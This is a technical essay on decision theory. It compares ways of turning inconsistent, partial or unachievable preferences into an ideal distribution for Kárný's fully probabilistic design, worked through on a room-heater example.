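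Averaging can also turn a small change in a wish into a large change in the ideal. If the person asks for comfort 60% of the time and hot 40% of the time, the wishes add up to exactly 100%, and the only candidate has comfort at 0.6. If the person raises the first wish to 61%, no distribution satisfies both wishes, so the designer averages, and comfort drops to 0.455. Potyka and Thimm list continuity as a requirement to prevent such jumps. Equal relaxation satisfies it in this example, moving comfort from 0.6 to 0.605.

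The starting guess matters too, even when the prior guess F₀ has negligible weight. Suppose the designer assumes that most people want a comfortable room and completes the wishes from a guess of 0.05 for cold, 0.75 for comfortable and 0.2 for hot. The wish for comfort leaves this guess unchanged, the wish for a hot room turns it into 0.0375, 0.5625, 0.4, and the average gives comfort 0.656 instead of 0.5. Using a flat guess, which looks neutral, means treating a cold room as no worse than a comfortable one until the person says otherwise.

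### Merging the wishes of several people

Suppose two people share the house, one asking for comfort and the other for a hot room. The same formula applies, but each multiplier λₖ is now one person's influence. If the first person has four fifths of the influence and the second has one fifth, the average is 0.18, 0.62 and 0.2. The case for averaging is stronger here, since neither person has changed their mind and a designer may have no grounds for preferring one to the other. *Implementable Prescriptive Decision Making* (Kárný, 2017) develops merging for self-interested participants who have no facilitator and won't spend much effort on reaching agreement.

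People often have opinions about only part of the behaviour. Kárný and Guy fill in the rest of each person's distribution from the compromise itself. The first occupant has asked for comfort at 0.7, so the designer divides the other 0.3 between cold and hot in the same ratio as the compromise. The compromise depends on these completed distributions, so the designer must solve for them all together. With a flat prior guess weighted the same as one occupant, the result is 0.21 for cold, 0.48 for comfort and 0.30 for hot. As the weight of the prior guess shrinks to zero, the result approaches 0, 0.65 and 0.35, which is the equal relaxation. Each occupant's spare probability then goes to the outcome the other wants, and none is left for cold. This result therefore differs from the simple average because of how the designer fills in the probabilities that the occupants didn't specify.

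Completing each wish before merging reduces each set of acceptable distributions to a single member. The alternative is to merge the sets directly. *A note on how Rényi entropy can create a spectrum of probabilistic merging operators* (2019) relates two ways of doing so, one based on squared distance and the other on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It describes maximum entropy as a well-justified way to represent one set, but says that how to represent several is still under discussion.

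In *A Normative Probabilistic Design of a Fair Government Decision Strategy*, Kárný and Kracík apply merging to a government whose citizens have different ideals. For each quantity, such as spending on a category of goods, each citizen states in a questionnaire the smallest value they would accept and the value that would sufficiently satisfy them. Citizens may skip questions, and a skipped quantity gets the widest range technically possible. Software then groups citizens with similar answers. The government's ideal is the average of the groups' ideals, weighted by group size.

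Because the divergence from a mixture of distributions is hard to evaluate, however, Kárný and Kracík compute their strategy by minimising an upper bound on it. They point out that this amounts to replacing that average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ideals together after raising each to the power of its weight. For the two occupants with equal weights, the change is small, and the geometric mean is 0.232, 0.501 and 0.268 after rescaling. But if the first occupant forbids a hot room, with the ideal 0.3, 0.7, 0, the average still gives hot a probability of 0.2 while the geometric mean gives it zero. The geometric mean would still give it zero if the first occupant represented one citizen in a million, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

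A method that starts from proportional influence thus gives every citizen a veto. Kárný and Kracík accept that the optimal strategy exists only if the citizens' ideals have some behaviours in common, and that otherwise the government must neglect some restrictions, but they don't say whose. They also warn that "unsaid wishes can hardly be respected", since the government's own strategy determines whatever citizens leave out. They provide formulas and a suggested procedure, but no trial on real citizens.

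The two means also represent different kinds of compromise. Suppose one occupant wants the room at about 18 degrees and the other at about 24, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one degree. The average has two peaks, so the ideal room is near 18 degrees half the time and near 24 the other half, which resembles taking turns. The geometric mean has a single peak at 21 degrees, midway between the two preferences, though neither occupant asked for that temperature.

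*Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) combines the two and reverses the order of the arguments in the earlier divergence, putting the compromise first and the given distribution second. The method divides the possible outcomes into regions, takes a geometric mean within each region where several distributions overlap, and adds the regions together with computed weights. It also computes the weights inside each geometric mean, so the user doesn't have to choose them. For the two original occupants, whose distributions overlap everywhere, these weights are almost exactly one half each, and the flat prior guess gets zero weight.

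The method removes the veto, but it can also lose what the occupants agree on. Suppose one occupant has the ideal 0.3, 0.7, 0 and the other 0, 0.6, 0.4. They overlap only on comfort, so each outcome forms its own region. The method compares distributions only within regions, and a region with one outcome leaves nothing to compare. With a flat prior guess, each outcome therefore gets one third, even though both occupants want the room to be comfortable most of the time. The method covers discrete distributions as well as continuous densities, but it seems a poor fit for a handful of outcomes, where a region can easily contain only one.

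*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of pooling methods, concludes that no pooling function is universally accepted or uniformly best. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people whose preferences are incomplete because their beliefs are imprecise. They show that if a principle of respecting unanimity counts silence as agreement, it lets one person's tastes determine the group's in most cases.

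### Preferences that run in a circle

When people compare options without giving numbers, their comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers comfortable to cold, cold to hot, and hot to comfortable. If "preferred" means "more probable", the ideal must satisfy q(comfortable) > q(cold) > q(hot) > q(comfortable). This would make q(comfortable) greater than itself, so the candidate set is empty. Relaxing each "greater than" to "at least as great as" makes the constraints consistent, but the only candidate then gives every outcome a probability of one third, which reflects none of the person's preferences.

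*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares two less drastic repairs. Both represent preferences as a graph, where each option is a point and each preference is an arrow from the preferred option to the other. One repair uses the complete ranking that can be reached by adding and removing the fewest arrows. For the cycle above, reversing any one arrow is enough, so three rankings tie for the best repair.

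Ties like this are common. The essay's enumeration covered every possible graph with up to five options, including graphs with missing comparisons. With three options, 28% of the graphs had a unique best repair, but with five only 10% did, and the average number of tied repairs rose from 2.6 to 9.4. Finding the best repairs is also NP-hard, so it can be slow when there are many options. Because the method must rank all the options, it also orders pairs that the person never compared.

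The other repair gives each option a score and fits the differences between scores to the stated preferences by least squares. The essay does this with an algorithm called HodgeRank, which is fast and gives a unique set of scores, up to an added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the options. If no comparison links two groups, the fit doesn't determine the offset between their scores, and the designer has to set it by convention.

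Least squares can use the strength of each preference. Suppose the person prefers comfortable to cold with strength 3, cold to hot with strength 1, and hot to comfortable with strength 1. Differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these strengths add up to 5. The fit subtracts a third of that excess from each, leaving 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67. Comfortable now ranks first, hot second and cold last. This ranking keeps the strong preference but reverses both weak ones, whereas the method of fewest changes would reverse only one. The designer can also give the strong preference more weight in the fit, though in this case the ranking stays the same. With three equal strengths, all the scores are equal, which gives the same indifference as before.

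The fit gives sensible results when the preferences are consistent but partly redundant. If someone prefers comfortable to cold and cold to hot, each with strength 1, comfortable ends up 2 points above hot. Adding a direct preference for comfortable over hot, also with strength 1, reduces the gap to 1.33. A method that added up the scores from each comparison would widen the gap, even though the direct preference is weaker than the one implied by the other two.

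Either repair can alter preferences that were already consistent. The essay reports how often each repair preserved a person's preferences within the largest groups of options where they were already complete and consistent. With five options, the method of fewest changes did so 97% of the time on average, and least squares 93%. If a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, the method of fewest changes provably keeps that order. For least squares, this is only a conjecture supported by computer checks. Neither repair extends satisfactorily to arbitrary inconsistent preferences between lotteries, which are options with uncertain results.

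The designer still has to turn the ranking or scores into an ideal distribution. A ranking gives consistent inequalities, so the candidate set is no longer empty. Scores can give a single distribution if the designer makes each probability proportional to exp(score). The scores above then give 0.15 for cold, 0.56 for comfortable and 0.29 for hot. Doubling all the strengths would make this distribution more extreme, so the designer needs to know what the person's scale means before relying on it.

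### When to ask again

Asking the person again takes time and attention. Kárný and Guy point to an approach that treats questioning as its own decision problem, weighing that time and attention against the improvement in the resulting decision. A designer can apply this by working out the best strategy under each repair. If the strategies agree, asking which repair to use would improve the decision little.

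In the heater example, equal relaxation, comfort first and hot first all lead to heating 88% of the time, once the designer has reserved a probability of 0.01 for cold. Asking the person to rank the two wishes would therefore make almost no difference. Averaging leads to heating 57% of the time, mainly because it gives cold a much higher probability. It would be more useful to ask the person how bad a cold room would be, even though neither of the contradictory wishes is about cold.

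When there are more wishes, the designer also needs to know which ones cause the inconsistency. Thimm uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. For each wish, the designer calculates how much adding it increases the inconsistency, averaged over every possible order of adding the wishes. Suppose the person also wants the room cold at least 10% of the time, which raises the total excess to 0.2. The comfort and hot wishes each account for 0.083 of this and the cold wish for 0.033, so the designer should start with the first two.

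If the contradiction comes from a misunderstanding, asking the person is better than any repair. They may have meant that the room should be hot for 40% of the evening rather than 40% of the day. If the evening lasts six hours, that is 10% of the day, which is compatible with comfort 70% of the time. The designer could not work this out from the original two numbers. The designer should also ask before adopting a repair that forbids something the person never mentioned or gives up a wish that may concern safety.

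A repair is reasonable if the excess is small enough to be a rounding error, as with 0.7 and 0.31, or if the heater has to run before anyone can answer. Asking again also does little for a real disagreement between people, who may repeat their wishes, though they can still discuss how much influence each should have. For a single person, niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* suggests reporting the inconsistencies together with their best resolutions, so that the person can choose among these instead of starting again.

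## Handling wishes the environment cannot satisfy

If candidates exist but no strategy can produce any of them, the designer can either keep the unreachable ideal and let the strategy come as close as it can, or replace the wish with the best result the environment allows. Suppose the person wants the room comfortable 90% of the time, but even running the heater constantly achieves only 60%. The designer can then keep the ideal probability of comfort at 0.9 or lower it to 0.6.

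### Keeping the wish or cutting it

In their 2006 formulation, Kárný and Guy let the user specify an ideal that no strategy can reach. The one exception is the starting state of the process. No strategy can influence that state, so they copied its actual distribution into the ideal. This does not change which strategy is best, because a wish about the starting state would add the same amount to every strategy's divergence.

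In a 2013 chapter, Kárný instead scales back the wish, so that the ideal does not put all its probability on the desired values. Kárný counts this as an advantage, since no decision can reach those values with certainty. Siváková and Kárný call the aims that their later version produces "ambitious but potentially reachable".

For the heater, the two policies lead to fairly similar behaviour. The table assumes even odds on the actions.

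| Ideal | Cold, comfortable, hot | Heater on | Room comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish kept | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 70% | 51% |
| Only comfort cut | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 58% | 47% |
| All outcomes copied from constant heating | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 68% | 50% |

Lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 and splitting the rest evenly gives the least comfort, because the ideal then assigns a cold room a higher probability than constant heating does. A designer who lowers the desired probability should therefore copy the whole distribution of outcomes, as Kárný does. If the comparison leaves out the actions ("leave to the fate"), all three ideals lead to constant heating.

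Cutting the wish discards the information that the person wanted more than 60%, which matters if the equipment improves. Suppose a new heater has a setting that matches the original wish exactly, making the room cold, comfortable and hot with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Its divergence from the ideal in the last row is 0.241, while constant heating with the old equipment has a divergence of zero, so the controller would prefer the old setting.

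Kárný's method avoids this by recalculating the ideal before every decision, using the latest environment model. The person names the desired values but no probability, so the target rises once the model includes the better setting. A designer who has been given a probability should keep it and aim for that number or the best achievable probability, whichever is lower. However, recalculation turns errors in the model into errors in the goal. If early data wrongly suggest that constant heating brings comfort only 40% of the time, the target will be only 40%.

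Another drawback of keeping the wish is that the person can get more heating by exaggerating it. Suppose the person also wants the heater off 80% of the time, and the designer writes both numbers into the ideal. The best strategy then heats 37% of the time. If the person asks for comfort 99% of the time instead of 90%, this rises to 55%, although the heater can't achieve either level of comfort. A larger impossible demand implicitly gives that wish more weight against the person's other wishes. If the designer instead copies the outcomes of constant heating, both demands give the same ideal and the heater runs 35% of the time.

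The designer has to replace wishes that give every strategy an infinite divergence, such as "never hot" and "always comfortable". For "never hot", the replacement is the lowest achievable probability of being hot, which is 10%, with the heater always off.

### Asking whether to revise the wish

A designer can also keep the original wish on record, work out the nearest achievable result and show the person both. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki developed this approach for decisions with several goals. He argues that people think more readily about levels they want to reach than about trade-offs. A shopper, for example, sets out to buy milk, bread and a shirt, and considers extras only if there is money left.

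Let q be the list of results a strategy achieves, stated so that lower is better, and q̄ the levels the person asked for. Wierzbicki's method picks the strategy with the lowest score

s(q) = −‖q − q̄‖² + ρ‖(q − q̄)₊‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the subscript + keeps the goals that fall short and sets the others to zero, and ρ is a number above 1. Falling short raises the score and doing better than asked lowers it. When every goal is out of reach, the method finds the nearest achievable result. When the goals are modest, it goes beyond them, whereas an ideal distribution treats extra comfort as a deviation. Wierzbicki proves that the result is Pareto optimal whether or not the requested levels are attainable. This means that no other available result is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

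In the heater example, suppose the person wants to be uncomfortable at most 10% of the time and to run the heater at most 20% of the time. With ρ = 2, the method runs the heater 35% of the time, which makes the room comfortable 40% of the time. The designer would report these figures and ask whether the person accepts them or wants to change the goals.

The result depends on how the designer scales the goals. If a percentage point of discomfort counts double, the heater runs 68% of the time. Wierzbicki regards the choice of scale as a technical matter, separate from the choice of trade-offs. That view is hard to accept for a single calculation, given how much the scale changes the result here. It is more reasonable when the person can see each result and respond, because a poor scale then leads only to an extra round of questions.

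### Choosing a reachable goal for several attributes

"The best the environment allows" has a clear meaning for one attribute but not for several, because the best decision for one may be poor for another. Suppose the person also cares about each hour's electricity bill, which depends on the heater and on other appliances. The bill is low with probability 0.9 when the heater is off and 0.2 when it is on. In his chapter, Kárný tries three ways of setting a goal in such cases and adopts the last.

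The earliest version gives each attribute the best marginal distribution that any decision could provide. The designer can easily add or drop an attribute, and needs to learn only the marginals, which takes far less data than learning the joint distribution.

In the heater example, this version sets the ideal probability of comfort to 0.6, the value under "on", and that of a low bill to 0.9, the value under "off". But a strategy that heats with probability x makes the room comfortable with probability 0.3 + 0.3x and the bill low with probability 0.9 − 0.7x. The probability of comfort reaches 0.6 only at x = 1, where the probability of a low bill is 0.2. The ideal is therefore again unreachable, which is why Kárný dropped this version.

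In the next version, the ideal takes every marginal from the single decision that maximises the probability of satisfying all the attributes at once, which guarantees that the marginals are achievable together. Kárný rejected this version too, because of the two-attribute example introduced earlier. Here are the example's full probabilities, with the two decisions labelled A and B.

| | Both satisfied | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | First attribute in total | Second attribute in total |
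|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Decision B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Decision A has a 0.40 probability of satisfying both attributes, compared with 0.30 for B, so this version selects A. But Kárný requires the desired values of each attribute to be more probable than all the others, and B meets this requirement for both attributes while A meets it for neither.

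The final version gives each attribute i a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one. It selects the decision d̄ that maximises

Σ wᵢ P(attribute i takes a desired value | d),

and copies all the marginals from d̄. In the example it selects B whatever the weights, because B is better on each attribute.

The selected decision, d̄, is always Pareto optimal among the available decisions. If another decision gave every attribute at least as high a probability of a desired value as d̄ does, and gave one attribute a higher probability, its weighted sum of probabilities would be larger. This is impossible, because d̄ has the largest sum. The proof needs every weight to be positive. If the bill had zero weight, two equally comfortable settings would tie, and the method could pick the more expensive one.

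Kárný gives three ways to set the weights. The person can state them, though Kárný considers this rarely realistic. The designer can make them equal, or can try different weights and keep those whose selected decision is most likely to satisfy all the attributes together. Kárný expects the last method to work better than equal weights but hasn't analysed the general case. This method again requires the joint distribution, and it can't select decision A, because no weights do.

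Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee, since it allows the designer to sacrifice one attribute almost entirely. For the heater, "on" has the larger weighted sum when the weight on comfort is above 0.7, and "off" has the larger sum when it is below 0.7. Equal weights therefore give an ideal with a comfort probability of only 0.3. When the weight rises just above 0.7, the probability of comfort jumps to 0.6 and the probability of a low bill falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Heating half the time would give probabilities of 0.45 for comfort and 0.55 for a low bill, which is also Pareto optimal, but the method never copies its marginals from a mixture of decisions. A designer who wants a compromise can set a minimum for one attribute and maximise the other. For instance, requiring comfort at least half the time means heating two thirds of the time and getting a low bill 43% of the time.

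Siváková and Kárný later used a weighted sum of the probabilities of desired states and desired actions. In *Model-based preference quantification*, Kárný and Siváková (2023) develop the method further to balance conflicting wishes about states and actions.

### When one attribute is worthless without the other

Kárný's example counts against decision A only if the person values each attribute on its own. Someone who needs both attributes at once should choose A.

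Research on performance targets covers both kinds of person. According to *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis* (Yan, Huynh and colleagues, 2013), Bordley and Kirkwood define a target-oriented decision maker as one whose utility depends only on which targets are met. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some of these preferences to the ways engineered systems fail. A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if at least one does. A person with series preferences should choose A. A person with parallel preferences should choose B, which satisfies at least one attribute 90% of the time, compared with 50% for A.

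Most people probably fall somewhere between. Let satisfying both attributes be worth 1, neither 0, the first alone u₁ and the second alone u₂. Then A is worth 0.40 + 0.05(u₁ + u₂) on average and B is worth 0.30 + 0.30(u₁ + u₂). A is better when u₁ + u₂ is below 0.4. If the two attributes matter equally, this means one alone is worth less than a fifth of having both. The example supports Kárný's verdict for a wide range of preferences, but it doesn't rule out A for everyone.

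The weighted sum assumes that u₁ and u₂ add up to 1, so satisfying one attribute is worth the same whether or not the other is satisfied. Kárný criticises this independence assumption in standard utility methods, but using the weighted sum to select a decision reintroduces it.

Yan and colleagues avoid the assumption by giving a value to every combination of targets. With five attributes, this means 30 values, even after fixing "none" at 0 and "all" at 1. To ask fewer questions, they derive the values of combinations from those of single attributes, using a formula with one extra parameter.

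For a person who needs both attributes, defining "both satisfied" as a single yes-or-no attribute works better than switching back to the version that selected A. The probability of "yes" is 0.40 under A and 0.30 under B, so the weighted sum selects A and the ideal keeps the 0.40. The earlier version copies only A's marginals into the ideal, and those marginals also fit an ideal that never satisfies both attributes together.

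Even then, the desired value has a probability below one half. Kárný rejected A for this fault, but here no decision can do better. When the environment limits what is possible, the designer can't require desired values to be more probable than the rest, and can only prefer decisions that make them more probable.

### Why the designer doesn't simply take the best decision

Having found d̄, the designer could take that decision every time and dispense with the ideal. Kárný gives two reasons against this.

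The designer usually has to learn the environment model from experience, and always taking the decision that currently looks best can stop the learning. Suppose the designer estimates the chance of comfort from past frequencies and has tried the heater twice. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the room was uncomfortable both times, so the estimate for heating is zero. Once the room has been comfortable with the heater off, "off" looks better, so the heater never runs again and no new data can correct the estimate. In one of Kárný's simulations, a strategy that always took d̄ chose the worse of two decisions in all 100 rounds.

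Kárný also tried a one-step calculation that accounted for the uncertainty in the estimates, but the resulting strategy was more cautious and explored even less. Fully probabilistic design avoids this problem by randomising. As long as the ideal gives every action a positive probability and the divergences are finite, the strategy keeps trying every action occasionally. Kárný conjectures that this exploration fades at a suitable rate as the estimates improve, and the simulations support this.

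The other reason is that the choice of d̄ is based on only one step ahead. When decisions affect later states, repeating the best immediate choice can be inefficient and can even make the controlled system unstable. With the earlier safety rule against heating a hot room, for example, the backward calculation includes how heating now affects the next hour, but the choice of d̄ ignores it.

Neither reason applies to a single decision in a well-understood environment, where randomising only reduces comfort. A controller that chooses d̄ for comfort alone keeps the room comfortable 60% of the time, while the strategy designed from the same outcomes with even odds on the actions does so 50% of the time.

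## Selecting one candidate by minimum divergence

Fully probabilistic design needs a single ideal distribution, but the candidate set usually contains many. In *Preference Elicitation within Framework of Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Strategies*, Kárný and Guy (2019) propose a general rule for choosing one. For each candidate, the designer finds the strategy that comes closest to it and notes the remaining divergence. The designer then selects the candidate with the smallest remaining divergence. Kárný and Guy illustrate the rule on a control task with a linear model and Gaussian noise.

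Write c_r for the distribution over behaviours that strategy r produces, and C for the candidate set. The selected ideal q* satisfies

q* ∈ arg min over q in C of [ min over r of D(c_r||q) ].

The two minimisations can be done in either order, so the rule amounts to finding the closest pair of achievable distribution and candidate. The rule uses ∈ because several candidates can tie.

Kárný and Siváková justify the rule by saying that it "adds no extra wishes or constraints" to those the person expressed. They call this obvious and give no proof. The intuition is that the ideal should depart from what the equipment can do only as far as the wishes require. The rule also uses the same measure that the designer will later use to judge strategies. However, it always favours the goal that is easiest to approach, and a person who states a wish loosely may have had a harder goal in mind.

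### A wish about a single event

Suppose an event E, such as "the room is comfortable", must have ideal probability β, and some strategy gives it probability p. The divergence of the strategy's distribution c from a candidate q is

D(c||q) = p ln(p/β) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−β)) + p D(c_E||q_E) + (1−p) D(c_N||q_N).

Here c_E and q_E are the distributions among behaviours in which E happens, and c_N and q_N are those among behaviours in which it doesn't. The wish fixes β and leaves q_E and q_N free, so the designer can make the last two terms zero by setting q_E = c_E and q_N = c_N. The best ideal is therefore the strategy's own distribution, multiplied by β/p inside the event and by (1−β)/(1−p) outside it. The remaining divergence is

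p ln(p/β) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−β)).

For "comfortable at least 90% of the time", no strategy gets p above 0.6. The remainder grows as β moves further above p, so the rule sets β to 0.9, the lowest value the preference allows. The remainder is 1.033 if the heater stays off, 0.626 if it runs half the time and 0.311 if it always runs, so the rule selects constant heating. The ideal paired with it rescales the outcomes of constant heating, raising the probability of comfort from 0.6 to 0.9 and reducing the probabilities of cold and hot to a quarter of their former values, 0.025 and 0.075.

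Constant heating never uses "off", so the selected ideal gives "off" zero probability unless the designer adds the earlier requirement that every allowed action have a positive probability.

### Choosing the outcomes, then the actions

For one step, the smallest divergence any strategy can reach is −ln h, with h = Σ rᴵ(a) exp(−d(a)) as before. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising h.

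Reducing any d(a) can only increase h, whatever the action rule. Kárný and Siváková use this to split the problem into two steps. For each action, they first choose the ideal outcomes closest to the modelled ones, among those the wishes allow. They then choose the action rule that maximises Σ rᴵ(a) exp(−dᵒ(a)), where dᵒ(a) is the divergence resulting from the first step.

Suppose the person wants 90% comfort after either action. The first stage gives the following.

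| | Ideal cold, comfortable, hot | dᵒ(a) | exp(−dᵒ(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0.086, 0.900, 0.014 | 1.033 | 0.356 |
| Heater on | 0.025, 0.900, 0.075 | 0.311 | 0.733 |

In the second stage, h is an average of 0.356 and 0.733, weighted by the ideal action probabilities. Equal probabilities give an h of 0.544 and a divergence of 0.608. Raising the probability of "on" increases h, so h is largest when that probability is 1, and the divergence is then 0.311 again.

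With several steps, d(a) also includes the divergence from later steps, which doesn't depend on the current step's ideal outcomes. The designer can therefore choose the ideal outcomes for each step separately, and later steps affect only the choice of actions.

The split works when the wishes constrain the outcomes of each action in each state separately. Wishes about totals can link the two factors, and then the designer has to search over both together. The earlier wishes, for comfort at least half the time and the heater off at least 80% of the time, are an example, and no strategy can meet both. The selected candidate, in which the room is comfortable 45% of the time with the heater off and 72% with it on, leaves a divergence of 0.042. The candidate tried earlier, with the same outcomes for either action, left 0.235.

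The best strategy for this ideal heats 20% of the time and makes the room comfortable 36% of the time. It nearly fulfils the wish about the heater but misses the wish for comfort by 14 percentage points, even though the remaining divergence is small.

### Ties between achievable candidates

The wish for the room to be comfortable at least half the time is achievable. Every strategy that heats at least two thirds of the time produces a distribution that is itself a candidate, so the remaining divergence is zero for all of these strategies. Minimizing divergence therefore doesn't single one out, although they differ noticeably. Heating two thirds of the time makes the room comfortable 50% of the time and hot 23%, while constant heating makes it comfortable 60% of the time and hot 30%.

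The same happens whenever the wishes are achievable, because the minimum divergence is then zero and every achievable candidate reaches it. Minimum-divergence selection therefore chooses among ideals only when the wishes are unachievable or leave a single achievable candidate. A person whose wishes are achievable gets a guarantee that the strategy will fulfil them, but no help with what they left open.

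A designer can break the tie with a second criterion. Maximizing comfort leads to constant heating, and minimizing electricity use leads to heating two thirds of the time. Either choice relies on a preference that isn't in the original wish, so the designer should ask the person about it if the difference matters.

### The earlier rule and the reversed divergence

Kárný's 2013 chapter used a different rule. The designer first estimates the best strategy and combines it with the environment model to get an estimated optimal distribution P, then selects as the ideal the candidate q that minimises D(q||P). The ideal is the first argument of the divergence here, but the second in the 2019 rule.

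Kárný makes the correct distribution the first argument of the divergence, whether or not it is known. When it is unknown, he minimizes over that argument and uses a rough guess as the second. Under the 2013 rule, the ideal is the unknown correct distribution, the wishes are information about it, and P is the guess.

Kárný's candidates have fixed marginals for each attribute, copied from the selected decision. With one Lagrange multiplier for each value of each attribute, the solution is

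q(a, d) = P(a, d) Λ₁(a₁) Λ₂(a₂) … / J,

where a = (a₁, a₂, …) lists the attributes, d is the decision and J makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution has an exponential form, because ln(q/P) is a sum of one term for each attribute, minus a constant. The factors Λ don't depend on the decision, so the ideal keeps P's probability of each decision given the attributes.

The designer finds the factors by successive approximation. Each round adjusts every factor to give its attribute the right marginal, using the previous round's values for the other factors. Kárný conjectured that this procedure converges, and reported that numerical experiments strongly supported the conjecture. It does converge with two attributes, as in his published simulation. It may not with three strongly correlated attributes, because each adjustment corrects for the whole error and the combined adjustments overshoot.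 Suppose three thermometers in one room each read "warm" half the time, with correlations of 0.9 between them, and the ideal marginal for "warm" is 0.6. In a symmetric example of this kind, the logarithm of each correction runs 0.41, −0.32, 0.98, −1.29, moving further from a solution. Updating one factor at a time, with the latest values of the others, avoids the problem.

A harder problem is getting a good estimate of the best strategy. Kárný learns this estimate from past decisions, weighting each one by the predicted probability that it leads to a desired outcome. If the desired outcome is comfort, an hour of heating might count 0.6 and an hour without heating 0.3. If the heater has run half the time, the estimated best strategy heats two thirds of the time. If the heater has run a tenth of the time, the estimated strategy heats only 18% of the time, because the estimate still largely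 reflects past habits. Kárný describes the weighting as ad hoc.

The table applies the rules to the wish for 90% comfort. The last row uses maximum entropy, another way to complete a partly specified distribution.

| Rule | Ideal cold, comfortable, hot | Ideal probability of "on" | Remaining divergence | Best strategy heats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule | 0.025, 0.9, 0.075 | 1 | 0.311 | 100% |
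| 2013 rule, estimate of 67% | 0.053, 0.9, 0.047 | 0.77 | 0.467 | 79% |
| 2013 rule, estimate of 18% | 0.079, 0.9, 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.812 | 34% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.706 | 70% |

The first three rows differ because the 2013 rule starts from an estimated strategy, while the 2019 rule finds the strategy and the ideal together and needs no estimate. The order of the arguments doesn't cause the differences, since both orders give the same rescaled distribution for a wish about one event and a given strategy.

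The order does matter for prohibitions. If the person asks for a room that is never hot and the estimated strategy always heats, the 2013 rule can produce the ideal 0.143, 0.857, 0 at a divergence of just 0.357. As explained earlier, such an ideal can't rank strategies, but the designer discovers this only after selecting it. Under the 2019 rule, the remaining divergence is infinite for every candidate, so the designer sees the problem during selection. Kárný's chapter avoids this problem by allowing only candidates with positive probability everywhere.

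When wishes are about averages, the 2019 rule can fail to identify a best candidate. Constant heating gives an average of 22 degrees. Suppose the person wants 23, and the ideal may include any temperature. The designer could keep 99.9% of the achievable distribution and assign the remaining 0.1% to a temperature of 1,022 degrees. The average is then 23, and the divergence is only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Rarer and hotter extremes bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no best candidate exists. The 2013 rule excludes this ideal, because D(q||P) is infinite when q includes a temperature that has zero probability under P. To use the 2019 rule with averages, the designer should limit the range of outcomes or the shape of the ideal. For example, if both distributions must be normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, raising the average by one degree gives a divergence of 1/18,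 or about 0.056.

### Maximum entropy

If P is uniform, minimising D(q||P) selects the candidate q with the highest entropy, so the choice requires neither an environment model nor an estimated strategy.

For the wish of 90% comfort, maximum entropy divides the other 10% evenly between cold and hot and gives the two actions even odds. This ideal was the earlier example of keeping an unreachable wish. For the wish of comfort at least half the time, maximum entropy also selects a single ideal, with 25% cold, 50% comfortable, 25% hot and even odds for the two actions. However, the best strategy for that ideal heats 55% of the time and makes the room comfortable only 47% of the time, even though the heater could have fulfilled the wish.

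Its answer also depends on how the designer lists the outcomes. Suppose the designer splits "hot" into "hot" and "very hot", which are equally likely under the environment model. For the wish of 90% comfort, the three uncomfortable outcomes now get 0.033 each. Cold previously got 0.05, so the best strategy now heats 76% of the time instead of 70%. The split doesn't change the 2019 rule's answer, because that rule divides the remaining probability in proportion to the environment model's probabilities.

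The same principle can complete a utility function. Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, considers a person who can rank all the outcomes but hasn't given their utilities. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. The increases in utility from each outcome to the next better one are then non-negative and sum to one, like probabilities, so one can choose the increases with the greatest entropy. If only the ranking is known, the increases are equal. A person who ranks comfortable above hot and hot above cold gets utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the controller always heats, since "on" has an average utility of 0.75 and "off" has 0.35.

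Extra information can be added as constraints. In one of Abbas's examples, Kim is planning a party and values the possible results at between $0 and $100. Kim's utility is 0.32 at $20, 0.57 at $40, 0.67 at $50 and 0.95 at $90. Maximum entropy joins these points with straight lines, which implies that Kim is risk-neutral between them. If the analyst knows that Kim dislikes risk, they can replace the uniform reference with a risk-averse one, which makes the lines curve. Observed choices can also serve as constraints, since choosing one lottery over another implies that the chosen lottery's average utility is at least as high.

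Abbas calls the result unbiased, meaning that it doesn't arbitrarily assume preferences for which there is no information. Kárný and Siváková give a similar reason for their 2019 rule, but the two approaches differ on whether the environment should matter. Abbas holds that the utility of an outcome shouldn't depend on how likely it is, and that two problems with the same preference information should get the same utilities. The 2019 rule deliberately lets the environment affect the ideal. If a different heater left the person cold 30% of the time and hot 10%, the selected ideal probabilities of cold, comfortable and hot would change from 0.025, 0.9 and 0.075 to 0.075, 0.9 and 0.025, although the person's wishes were the same. Such an ideal partly describes the equipment, so it suits someone setting a target for one controller but not someone who wants a lasting record of a person's tastes.

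### What Shore and Johnson's axioms justify

The best-known justification for minimising divergence comes from John Shore and Rodney Johnson, who in 1980 derived the principle from axioms about inference. They considered someone who has a prior distribution and then learns the values of certain averages under the true distribution. Their axioms require a unique answer that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The answer must also be the same whether one treats independent systems, or disjoint subsets of the outcomes, separately or together. Minimising D(new||prior), with the unknown distribution as the first argument, is the method that satisfies these axioms.

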